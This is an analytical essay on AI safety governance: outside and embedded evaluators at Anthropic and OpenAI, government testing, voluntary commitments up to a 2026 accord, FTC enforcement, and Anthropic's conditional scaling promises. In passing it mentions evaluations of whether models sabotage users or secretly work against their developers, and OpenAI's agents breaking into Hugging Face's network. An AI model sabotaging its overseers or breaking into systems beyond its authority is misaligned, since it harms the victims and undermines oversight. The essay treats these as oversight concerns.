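Government testers know secrets about weapons and foreign hackers that a company can't learn by hiring more staff. They may also find a flaw before criminals do, and a company can tell its customers about the tests. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* reported that when Microsoft signed with CAISI, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, called rigorous testing "essential to building trust and confidence".

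OpenAI seems to value these benefits. After officials stopped CAISI's public work, OpenAI talked to the administration about preserving the agency's power and later asked policymakers to give CAISI more money. It may also have preferred a familiar civilian agency to security officials who could be quicker to see a model as a threat.

The government can examine a model without its safeguards, which it couldn't do by buying the public version. It also gets time to protect its computers before hackers can use the model. A senior US official gave this reason for asking OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

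The June order also gives officials a say in which companies get early access to the most capable models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that an administration could use this against companies it dislikes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. He has some grounds for concern, since in April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. Officials were reportedly worried about his past at Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Defense Department.

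### Evaluators inside the companies

A tester who receives only a finished model can't see how the company trained it, what went wrong in the process or what staff said about it. In September 2026 Amodei therefore promised to let embedded evaluators work inside Anthropic. These outside assessors, with access close to that of an employee, would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. Amodei also considers them essential to any agreement to slow down, because without them rivals would have to trust each other's claims of compliance.

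Outside evaluators may have to take a developer's answers on trust. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report on whether Claude might sabotage its users or developers. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR said it had to assume that many of Anthropic's answers were in good faith. It also said its own methods wouldn't work against a developer trying to deceive it.

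On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company computers, desks and roughly the same internal tools as its own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access:

| Level | What the evaluator can see | What it can publish |
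|---|---|---|
| 1 | Material for a narrow investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More internal information | Its findings without approval, though Anthropic can require some redactions |
| 3 | Nearly what an employee can see | About the same as at level 2 |

METR is the only evaluator at the third level, while SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is at the first. At the upper two levels, Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. These are better terms than either company first wanted. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what evaluators published because they feared for their trade secrets.

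Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where American regulators station examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than anyone outside. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag, in *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that the comparison weakens Anthropic's case. He said large banks get whole teams of examiners and have decades of established procedure, while "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell expects METR's staff to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, but he still prefers the arrangement to having none.

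A bank examiner's agency can also order a bank to change, whereas METR can't order Anthropic to do anything. METR can publish its findings, though, while a bank examiner's usually stay confidential. Even legal power doesn't guarantee results. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve found that its supervisors had noticed serious weaknesses there but hadn't made the bank fix them quickly enough.

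### What OpenAI has delivered

Altman matched Amodei's pledge the same day. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to check whether OpenAI's training encouraged its models to work secretly against their developers, whether the models have tried to do so inside the company, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect it. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz calls the partners good and the investigations worthwhile, but says the access doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

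These assessments have considerable limits. Apollo can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), and METR's assessment is narrower than the one it proposed.

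Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asks readers to imagine being an employee who has no access to Slack and may discuss company information only with approved colleagues.

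OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also says evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the approved list. Apollo's terms include some protection against censorship. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions.

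Employees may hesitate to talk to evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Balesni said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this account, and an outsider can't tell who is right. But the fear would reduce what evaluators learn even if the firings were justified.

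### When a test can inform customers

Buyers can't judge many safety measures themselves, so a tester might do it for them. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained when a signal of hidden quality works. For example, a degree can show employers that a worker is able if less able workers find it harder to get one. Similarly, a safety test helps customers only if an unsafe company has more to lose from it than a safe one.

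Suppose a company earns an extra 10 from customers if it can advertise a test, and the test costs it 1 in staff time and delay. If customers see a bad report, the company loses 6. The testers always clear a safe model and catch an unsafe one 80 per cent of the time. The company's expected gain from volunteering for the test depends on what customers see.

| What customers see | Safe company | Unsafe company |
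|---|---|---|
| Only that a test took place | 9 | 9 |
| Every report | 9 | −3.8 |
| Only reports that the company allows | 9 | 1 |

If customers see every report, the unsafe company has an 80 per cent chance of losing 6 and a 20 per cent chance of gaining 10. After the cost of the test, it expects to lose 3.8, so it does not volunteer, and customers can take volunteering as a good sign. If the company can hide a bad report, it has little to lose by trying. It could also try other testers. With three testers who each have an independent 80 per cent chance of catching the problem, it would get at least one clean report 49 per cent of the time.

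Customers currently learn little more from CAISI's tests than that a company has an agreement, as in the first row, because the agency has stopped publishing its findings. All of the best-known American developers except Meta have signed, so the agreement doesn't help a customer choose between OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. SecureBio's work at Anthropic resembles the third row, because Anthropic has to approve what SecureBio publishes. METR's arrangement with Anthropic is closest to the second row, apart from the redactions.

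Even when every report is published, volunteering for testing is a reliable sign of safety only if the testers have enough access. If limited access cuts their chance of catching an unsafe model from 80 to 40 per cent, the unsafe company expects to gain 2.6 from volunteering. In this example, once the chance drops below about 56 per cent, volunteering no longer distinguishes safe companies from unsafe ones. The complaints about approved staff and missing Slack messages therefore matter for how strongly a clean report indicates safety, as well as for how thorough it is.

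Testers have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how to get past a safeguard would help attackers. They could still publish a grade and a list of what they could not check. Secret results can also influence a company if they reach someone who can penalize it, as INPO's grades reached the nuclear operators' insurer.

### Who chooses the tester

An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to judge it leniently. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic says its evaluators should own no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Yet the first embedded evaluator it named was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, and the two already ran a joint business group. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop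 AI from going rogue*, a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic admits that standards for funding aren't settled, and it was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would cover their own costs.

Publicly funded testers don't need to charge fees, but they still need companies to give them access to models. In September 2026 Anthropic didn't give its Mythos 5.1 model to AISI, the best-funded public tester, though it had given similar American bodies access. AISI had no right to insist on testing the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* says this was the first time AISI had been left out of the tests before an Anthropic release. Anthropic said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. The White House had asked to review new models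 first, so AISI's exclusion may reflect American policy more than a wish to avoid a strict examiner.

A company that drops a tester may get bad publicity, which gives the tester some protection. AISI's exclusion made the news, and its director had to explain it to a parliamentary committee. This protection works best when the public has heard of the tester and the company has no respectable reason to refuse.

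Competition gives developers a reason to limit what evaluators see. An evaluator who works for several developers could carry one company's methods to another, which is why Anthropic doesn't show evaluators its model architecture. It also requires METR's embedded team to keep its work from METR colleagues, even those who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. METR has proposed that every developer allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Common terms would also make reports easier to compare. METR now works at both OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI has given it a narrower task. If METR finds more problems at Anthropic, customers won't know whether Anthropic is less safe or just let METR see more. A developer that expects customers to assume it is less safe has a reason to show its evaluators less.

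## What a voluntary commitment binds a company to

OpenAI and Anthropic gave outside evaluators access because they had promised to, and no law stops either company from ending that access. No statute enforces voluntary commitments, but some still bind a company much more than others. They can be compared by how precise each promise is, who checks whether the company keeps it, what happens if the company breaks it, and who can change it.

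### From a statement of intent to a statute

| Form | How precise | Who checks | What follows a breach | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intent | Usually vague | Anyone who remembers it | Embarrassment | The company, at any time |
| Published company policy | Sometimes very detailed | Mostly the company itself | Criticism, perhaps resignations | The company |
| Promise to a government | Usually broad, since several companies have to agree on the text | Often nobody in particular | Criticism and annoyed officials | Any company can withdraw |
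| Contract | Detailed | The other party | Damages, or the end of the deal | Both parties together |
| Statute | Detailed, and courts settle doubts | A regulator or a court | Fines or orders | The legislature |

OpenAI's promise in its Charter to stop competing with a safety-conscious project close to AGI was a statement of intent. Altman didn't need anyone's permission to leave it out of his April 2026 principles. By contrast, a bank can sue an AI developer that stores its data in breach of their contract, though other people harmed by the developer's model usually can't sue under that contract.

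A detailed company policy can restrict a developer more than a vague promise made at an event with a president. A statute can also strengthen a policy without dictating its contents. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1m per violation. Each developer writes its own framework and can revise it, but must publish any important change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

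### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises at the White House, which the law firm Slaughter and May summarised at the time. The companies promised to have insiders and outsiders test their systems before release, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief would need to copy the model. The remaining promises were to help outsiders report security flaws, develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publish their systems' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

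The promises had no dates and applied only to models more powerful than the best then available. The companies meant them to last until regulations covered the same issues. Slaughter and May noted that the companies already tested their models before release, and that the text didn't specify what the tests would involve or who would do them. A company could therefore keep the testing promise by continuing the tests it already ran.

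*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most systematic check on these promises. It uses a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. The companies were the original seven, eight that joined in September 2023, and Apple, which joined in July 2024. The average score was just over 50 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

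A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, because the researchers could score only what companies had made public, and companies have good reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. But a company could have an outsider inspect its defences and publish a verdict. Without something like that, nobody can tell whether a company is being secretive or careless. Nobody had set up a way to monitor the promises or to tell the public about progress, which the researchers called a key design flaw.

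The six best scores, all at least 60 per cent, went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, which were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Membership may have helped, but these are also among the largest AI companies and the ones under the most public scrutiny. The study had no comparison group of companies that had made no promises, so it can't show how much the promises changed companies' behaviour.

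Miller (2024), in *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, reports that in November 2024 all of the original seven companies except Inflection told a reporter in detail how they were keeping their commitments. Google had released SynthID, a tool for marking AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and Anthropic and OpenAI had given government institutes early access to new models. Miller noticed that none of the companies used the word "audit". Ben Buchanan, President Biden's AI adviser, said that companies had kept their promise to publish a report on testing with each major new system.

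Six months after Buchanan spoke, Google was late with its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google defended the delay by saying the first release had been "experimental". The 2023 commitment called for reports on "significant" public releases, but it was unclear whether these included experimental models that the public could use. Critics could accuse Google of breaking its word and Google could deny it, because no official was responsible for deciding who was right.

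### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

At a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, that it would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. In the framework, the company would define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how it would stay below that level. If it could not keep the risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

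The promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit was easier to check than the 2023 promises, because anyone can see whether a company has published a document by a certain date. The deadline seems to have had an effect, since Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their frameworks in the days before the summit. xAI published only a draft, which it said it would finish within three months but didn't finish until August 2025.

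METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Two of them, Nvidia and the programming start-up Magic, joined the commitments after the Seoul summit, so ten of the original sixteen signatories are on the list. The other six are IBM, Inflection, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi and the Chinese company Zhipu AI. None of the six faced a penalty, and most newspaper readers would not have known about their commitments.

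The Seoul commitments set a precise deadline but let the companies decide what their documents would contain. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria, many from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. The criteria are demanding, and a low score doesn't prove that a company is careless. But a company could keep its Seoul promise with a document that left most of the hard questions open, and it could set its own thresholds so high that no model would soon reach them.

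### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The Accord is a single page of 308 words. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026, together with Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Sundar Pichai for Google. On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

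Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. It describes four layers of controls and audits for each company:

- **Internal controls.** The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, during training and in use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also ensure that models don't hack into or enter technical systems "in unintended ways".
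- **Internal team.** A team inside the company makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- **External auditor.** An independent auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".
- **Board committee.** An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

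The Accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally" binding when asked. According to Mondaq, it contains no penalties and names no federal agency to supervise the companies. It also doesn't define who counts as independent, how an auditor should test, or what a board committee must do when it learns of a serious problem. The companies don't have to publish the audits. The Accord doesn't limit how fast they develop more capable models, although Amodei had called for such a limit two weeks earlier.

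Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The newsletter AI Central was harsher in *Incumbent Advantage*, arguing that the signatories already had all four layers and that the Accord asked for less than any of them had publicly demanded. It also criticized the text for using "should" throughout and setting no deadlines.

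The complaint about deadlines soon went out of date. On 3 December officials from the administration's AI task force met the six signatories and agreed on dates, as CNA reported:

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
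| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim to" have the board committee meet to review compliance |

These dates also count against AI Central's claim that the companies already had everything. A company with a working team and an auditor wouldn't need a month to get them, although the deadlines may be a formality for some signatories. Two details weaken the timetable: the companies only have to announce a process for the controls by the end of December, and they may hire auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. The board committee is supposed to make sure management keeps its commitments, but its meeting is the only item that the companies merely "aim" for.

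The same four questions can now be put to all three sets of promises.

| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | The Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How precise | Eight broad promises without dates | A dated document, with contents up to the company | Four layers, with dates added later |
| Who checks | Nobody in particular | Anyone can see if the document exists | An auditor and a board committee that the company chooses |
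| After a breach | No penalty | No penalty | No penalty, but officials follow the dates |
| Who can change it | Each company | Each company, including its own thresholds | Each company, while the signatories write standards together |

The Accord does best on the second question. In 2023 nobody had the job of checking, and now each company will at least have an auditor and a committee of directors to do it. Little has changed since 2023 on the last two questions. The officials who follow the dates can also leave office, as the Biden administration did within 18 months of receiving the 2023 promises.

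### Whether deception law makes a promise enforceable

Some lawyers think that voluntary promises are less voluntary than they look. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, can act against companies that deceive them. The argument runs:

1. A company tells the public that it takes certain safety measures.
2. The claim could influence customers who are choosing a product.
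3. The company doesn't take the measures.
4. It has therefore deceived its customers, and the FTC can act even though no law required the measures in the first place.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, applies this to the Accord and concludes that the FTC can enforce such commitments. He works for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and the FTC has used this method longest in privacy cases. In 2011 the FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly making it public. Facebook settled without a fine and promised not to mislead users again. In 2019 the FTC concluded that Facebook had broken the settlement, and the company paid $5bn.

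The case shows that a broken promise can become very expensive, but also that this can take years. Facebook was fined eight years after the first accusation, for breaking a formal order. The FTC usually can't impose a fine for a first deception. In the eight years after September 2018, frontier AI went from models that wrote a passable paragraph to agents that broke into another company's network.

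The FTC also has to prove that a promise was false, and how hard that is depends on the wording. If a signatory has no external auditor on 1 January 2027 and still tells customers that it follows the Accord, the FTC has a simple case. A promise of "robust" internal controls would be much harder to prove false, since a company can call almost any controls robust. "Operating as intended" is harder still to disprove, because the company decides what is intended, and a filter designed to be weak would pass. A company that promises it "will aim to" hold a board meeting has kept that promise if it tried to hold one.

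AI Central's point about the word "should" matters because a sentence about what every company should do is an opinion, which a company can't break. But in the Accord's last sentence, all six companies declare that they "are committed to doing this". The text also describes the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence. These two passages give the FTC a possible basis for enforcement because they turn the opinions into a claim about the signatories' own conduct, addressed partly to their customers.

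The earlier example of Alder and Birch shows how vague wording can weaken a promise. Going fast earned Alder 1 more than being careful, so a penalty had to be worth more than 1 on average to change its choice. If Alder has promised to be careful and the FTC can prove a breach half of the time, a penalty above 2 is enough. If vague wording cuts the chance of proof to 5 per cent, the penalty has to be above 20, which Alder can't pay because it owns only 8.

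Alder can also avoid liability more easily by withdrawing the promise and telling everyone that it is going fast, which deceives nobody. Deception law requires companies to be honest about how careful they are, but not to be careful. The law can even discourage promises, because a company's lawyers will notice that a rival that promised less has less to defend in court.

Promises to prevent harm to people other than customers can also be harder to enforce, because the FTC has to show that a false claim was likely to affect customers' decisions. It normally presumes this for explicit claims, but a company could reply that a bank choosing a chatbot doesn't care how the developer contains agents in its own tests. If customers don't care about safety measures that protect other people, a lie about those measures is harder to treat as deceiving customers. The FTC can also act against "unfair"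 practices that cause people substantial harm they can't reasonably avoid, but it can do so whether or not the company made a promise.

In 2024 the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a digital rights group, made a similar complaint to the FTC. It said that OpenAI wasn't meeting its reporting commitments under a White House executive order of October 2023 and no longer published details of its training data, according to Miller. The order expanded on the voluntary promises of July 2023, but the complaint didn't rest on those promises. They would have given weaker support to the point about training data, because the July promise to publish covered only a system's abilities, limits and suitable uses.

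Even when a case is clear, enforcement depends on whether the FTC is willing to bring it. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected in 2024 when the agency punished Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake product reviews, and under his leadership the FTC later cancelled its order against the company. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the agency to avoid legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". But according to Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation*, the FTC still pursues companies that make false statements about what their AI products can do. A broken safety promise could lead to a case of that kind.

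Ferguson's attitude also seems to have hardened after the Hugging Face break-in. By the end of September the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that Ferguson is a vice chair of the White House's AI task force, which is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies. The task force adopted its charter in October, according to Gold's *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). The FTC's investigation began before the Accord and concerns earlier incidents, so it can't yet show whether the agency would enforce the Accord.

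Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, advised taking the investigation "with a huge grain of salt". She told ABC News that Ferguson has said plainly that Trump decides what the agency does (*Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). If she is right, the president who signed the Accord with the six companies will also decide whether any of them is penalized for breaking it.

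### The Accord in Gan's model

Gan used his model of three racing developers to examine what would happen if all six companies kept every promise in the Accord. Safety research takes 5 per cent of computing power in his baseline. The Accord sets no minimum for this share, so Gan had to assume how far audits might raise it.

| Share for safety research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance under a common rule on speed |
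|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75.0% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

At a safety share of 25 per cent, the race is still about 13 times as dangerous as the common rule, partly because the developers respond to better safety by racing harder. Audits might instead make each hour of safety research more productive. In a version where safety knowledge grows a quarter faster, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent if nobody changed speed, but the developers speed up and it falls only to 66 per cent.

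But nearly all of the gap between 53.6 and 4.1 per cent comes from slowing development by years, and no government has proposed anything like that. Under the common rule, raising the share for safety research from 5 to 25 per cent lowers the danger by less than two percentage points.

A fairer comparison uses a milder common rule, one that may delay the developers by at most 12 months. With that rule, and safety research still at 5 per cent, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent. With five times as much safety research and no limit on speed, it is 53.6 per cent. In this model, a very large increase in safety research reduces the risk almost as much as a delay of up to a year. Gan is right that the Accord leaves the incentive to race in place. It is unclear whether its audits would lead to anything like five times as much safety research, and neither the text nor the December timetable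 requires any.

In Gan's model, turning the four layers into law wouldn't slow the race either, because each developer would still choose its own speed. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't hold, since each developer would gain by breaking its promise while the others kept theirs. Gan didn't model the audits themselves, so his results can't show how well they would catch a dangerous AI model.

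### The case for promises and the chemical industry's experience

Governments can get promises much faster than laws. The companies signed the Accord eleven weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply more than four years later. The first draft had no rules for such models, so legislators had to add them after the technology had advanced.

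The second advantage is flexibility. Mondaq argues that a rule on how a company organises its controls and tests may age better than a rule on exactly how to build a model. If a new danger appears, companies can change their tests within weeks. The Accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly and update their standards as models improve. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls this kind of self-regulation a positive step in many ways, though he sees open questions.

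Voluntary commitments can also make it easier to legislate later. Within two years, safety frameworks went from one company's policy to a commitment made in Seoul and then to a requirement in a California statute. By then legislators had a dozen examples to read, and the largest developers could hardly call the requirement impossible to meet. The Accord also leaves room for legislation, stating that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the 2023 commitments never led to a federal statute, although the White House said at the time that new laws would be necessary. Khan fears that Congress will let AI companies regulate themselves, as it did when social media companies asked to.

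Some of the best evidence on whether promises change behaviour in the meantime comes from the chemical industry. In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public trust in the industry collapsed, and in 1988 the main American trade association adopted a programme, Responsible Care. Members had to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution, plant safety and transport. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors, and the association didn't expel members that ignored the codes.

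*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members with other chemical companies, using a federal register in which factories must report the toxic chemicals they release. It followed more than 3,000 plants over the decade to 1996. Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others of similar size in the same line of business. After the programme began, the whole industry became cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members, and some results suggest they improved more slowly.

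King and Lenox's explanation is that a programme without penalties attracts companies that want its good name without doing the work. The public then learns little from membership, as with the unsafe company that volunteers for a test whose results it can hide. But their data can't rule out that the programme pushed the whole industry to improve, including companies that never joined, because a comparison between members and non-members would miss that.

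Gamper-Rabindran and Finger published two later studies in 2013. *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* found that members' plants released about 16 per cent more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants of non-members. But *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* found that membership cut accidents by more than two thirds. The results probably differ because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours, so the programme may have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

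If AI developers behave the same way, the Accord should work best against failures that hurt the developer itself, such as an agent that deletes the company's own files or leaks its secrets, and less well against failures that harm others. A break-in at another company is somewhere in between, because the victim suffers most of the damage but the developer faces bad press and investigations.

The Accord has an outside auditor for every member, which Responsible Care lacked at first. The chemical association added outside certification only in the 2000s, after the years that King and Lenox studied. But their explanation was about penalties as much as inspection, and the Accord has no procedure for removing a signatory that fails its audit. A nuclear operator with bad grades from INPO had to answer to its insurer and a regulator that could shut the plant, whereas an AI company with a bad audit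 answers to a committee of its own board and can keep the report private.

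## Commitments that depend on what rivals do

The promises made at the White House and in Seoul apply to each signatory whatever the others do. In developers' own safety policies, however, some of the most important promises often apply only while rivals behave in a certain way. An auditor therefore can't tell whether a company has kept those promises without also knowing what its rivals did.

| Form | Example | When the company may go fast |
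|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | "We will test every model for three months." | Never |
| Exception | "We will test for three months, but may stop if a rival skips its tests." | Once it finds a careless rival |
| Reciprocity | "We will test for three months if our rivals do." | Until it finds that its rivals are careful |

Exceptions and offers of reciprocity are both conditional commitments, and the same sentence can express either. Suppose Alder announces, "We will hold back dangerous models as long as Birch does the same." This is an exception if Alder is already holding back and will stop if Birch doesn't, or an offer of reciprocity if Alder will start holding back when Birch does.

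The difference matters when nobody is sure what Birch is doing. Under the exception, Alder has to be careful until it finds evidence that Birch is careless. Such evidence saves Alder money, so Alder has a reason to look for faults in Birch and judge them harshly. Birch gains little by proving that it is careful, since Alder has to be careful anyway. Under the offer of reciprocity, Alder may go fast until it has evidence that Birch is careful, so if Birch wants Alder to slow down, it has to slow down first and prove it.

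An exception can still deter Birch from going fast if Alder is certain to use it quickly. Birch then has to choose between both companies being careful, where it gets 3, and both going fast, where it gets 1. But if Alder only says that it "may" respond, Birch can hope to get 4 for a long time. A vague exception therefore does little to restrain Birch, and it also gives Alder an excuse to go fast.

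With more than two companies, the two forms of commitment can have opposite effects on safety. Suppose three developers have safety levels of 8, 6 and 2 on a scale of 10. If each may drop to just above the level of the least careful company, the first two can fall to 3. If each promises to match the most careful company, the other two rise to 8. But a promise to match that applies only when every rival is careful has no effect here, because the company at 2 keeps that condition from being met.

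### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic wrote in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's models outgrew its safety procedures, according to the text quoted by PC Gamer. The policy made an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. In the 2024 version, Anthropic also reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to admit how great the overall danger was and press the US government to act.

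Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) now separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations on its own. An appendix sets out three situations in which rivals' conduct creates a duty for Anthropic. The third row below isn't in the appendix, but it follows from what the appendix leaves out.

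| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model and no rival is close | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, as long as it believes it has "a significant lead" |
| Rivals are close, and all of them can make such an argument | To match or exceed their safety, with a delay if necessary |
| Rivals are close, and at least one can't make such an argument | No promise to delay |
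| A rival has a better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | "A significant effort" to match it, but not necessarily a delay |

The promise in the top row is unusual because it applies when caution does Anthropic the least harm and lapses when a rival catches up. The promise to match careful rivals is truly reciprocal, but it applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" about every competitor close to the frontier. If there are five such competitors, and each independently has a 90 per cent chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all five meet it is only 59 per cent. In mid-2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were practically level, so Anthropic was in the row without a promise unless all the leading companies could show that they were safe.

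Even the first two promises cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) defines these as models that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or that have probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. In November METR found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic could accept this finding and still conclude that its conditional promises didn't yet apply, because the July changes require the overall pace of progress to have roughly doubled. It isn't enough for progress to be much faster than it would have been without AI tools.

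### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

Anthropic's main reason for the change was the collective action problem. It wrote that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers "would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this hadn't happened yet but seemed likely enough to prepare for.

A further reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so could force the company to add very expensive safeguards or even to pause. Failing to declare it could mislead the public about the risk. The new policy removes some of that incentive but creates another, because Anthropic now decides whether it has a significant lead and whether the evidence about its rivals is strong,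 and either judgement can spare it a delay.

Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the companies had created the race by stalling regulation for years. He argues that they could have kept the race from escalating by pushing to turn their voluntary commitments into law. That would directly address the collective action problem, since a legal duty to pause would bind Anthropic's rivals too. But his argument concerns what the companies should have done earlier, and it doesn't settle what one company should do without such a law.

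Olle Häggström, a mathematician who writes about AI risk, rejects making restraint conditional on what rivals do. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), he argues that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever others do. Anthropic could reply that its delay achieves nothing if a less careful company gets there first. Gan's model partly supports Häggström, because one developer's restraint reduced the danger in it even though its rivals kept racing. But all three developers in that model are equally careful, so it doesn't show whether careless ones would take over, as Anthropic fears.

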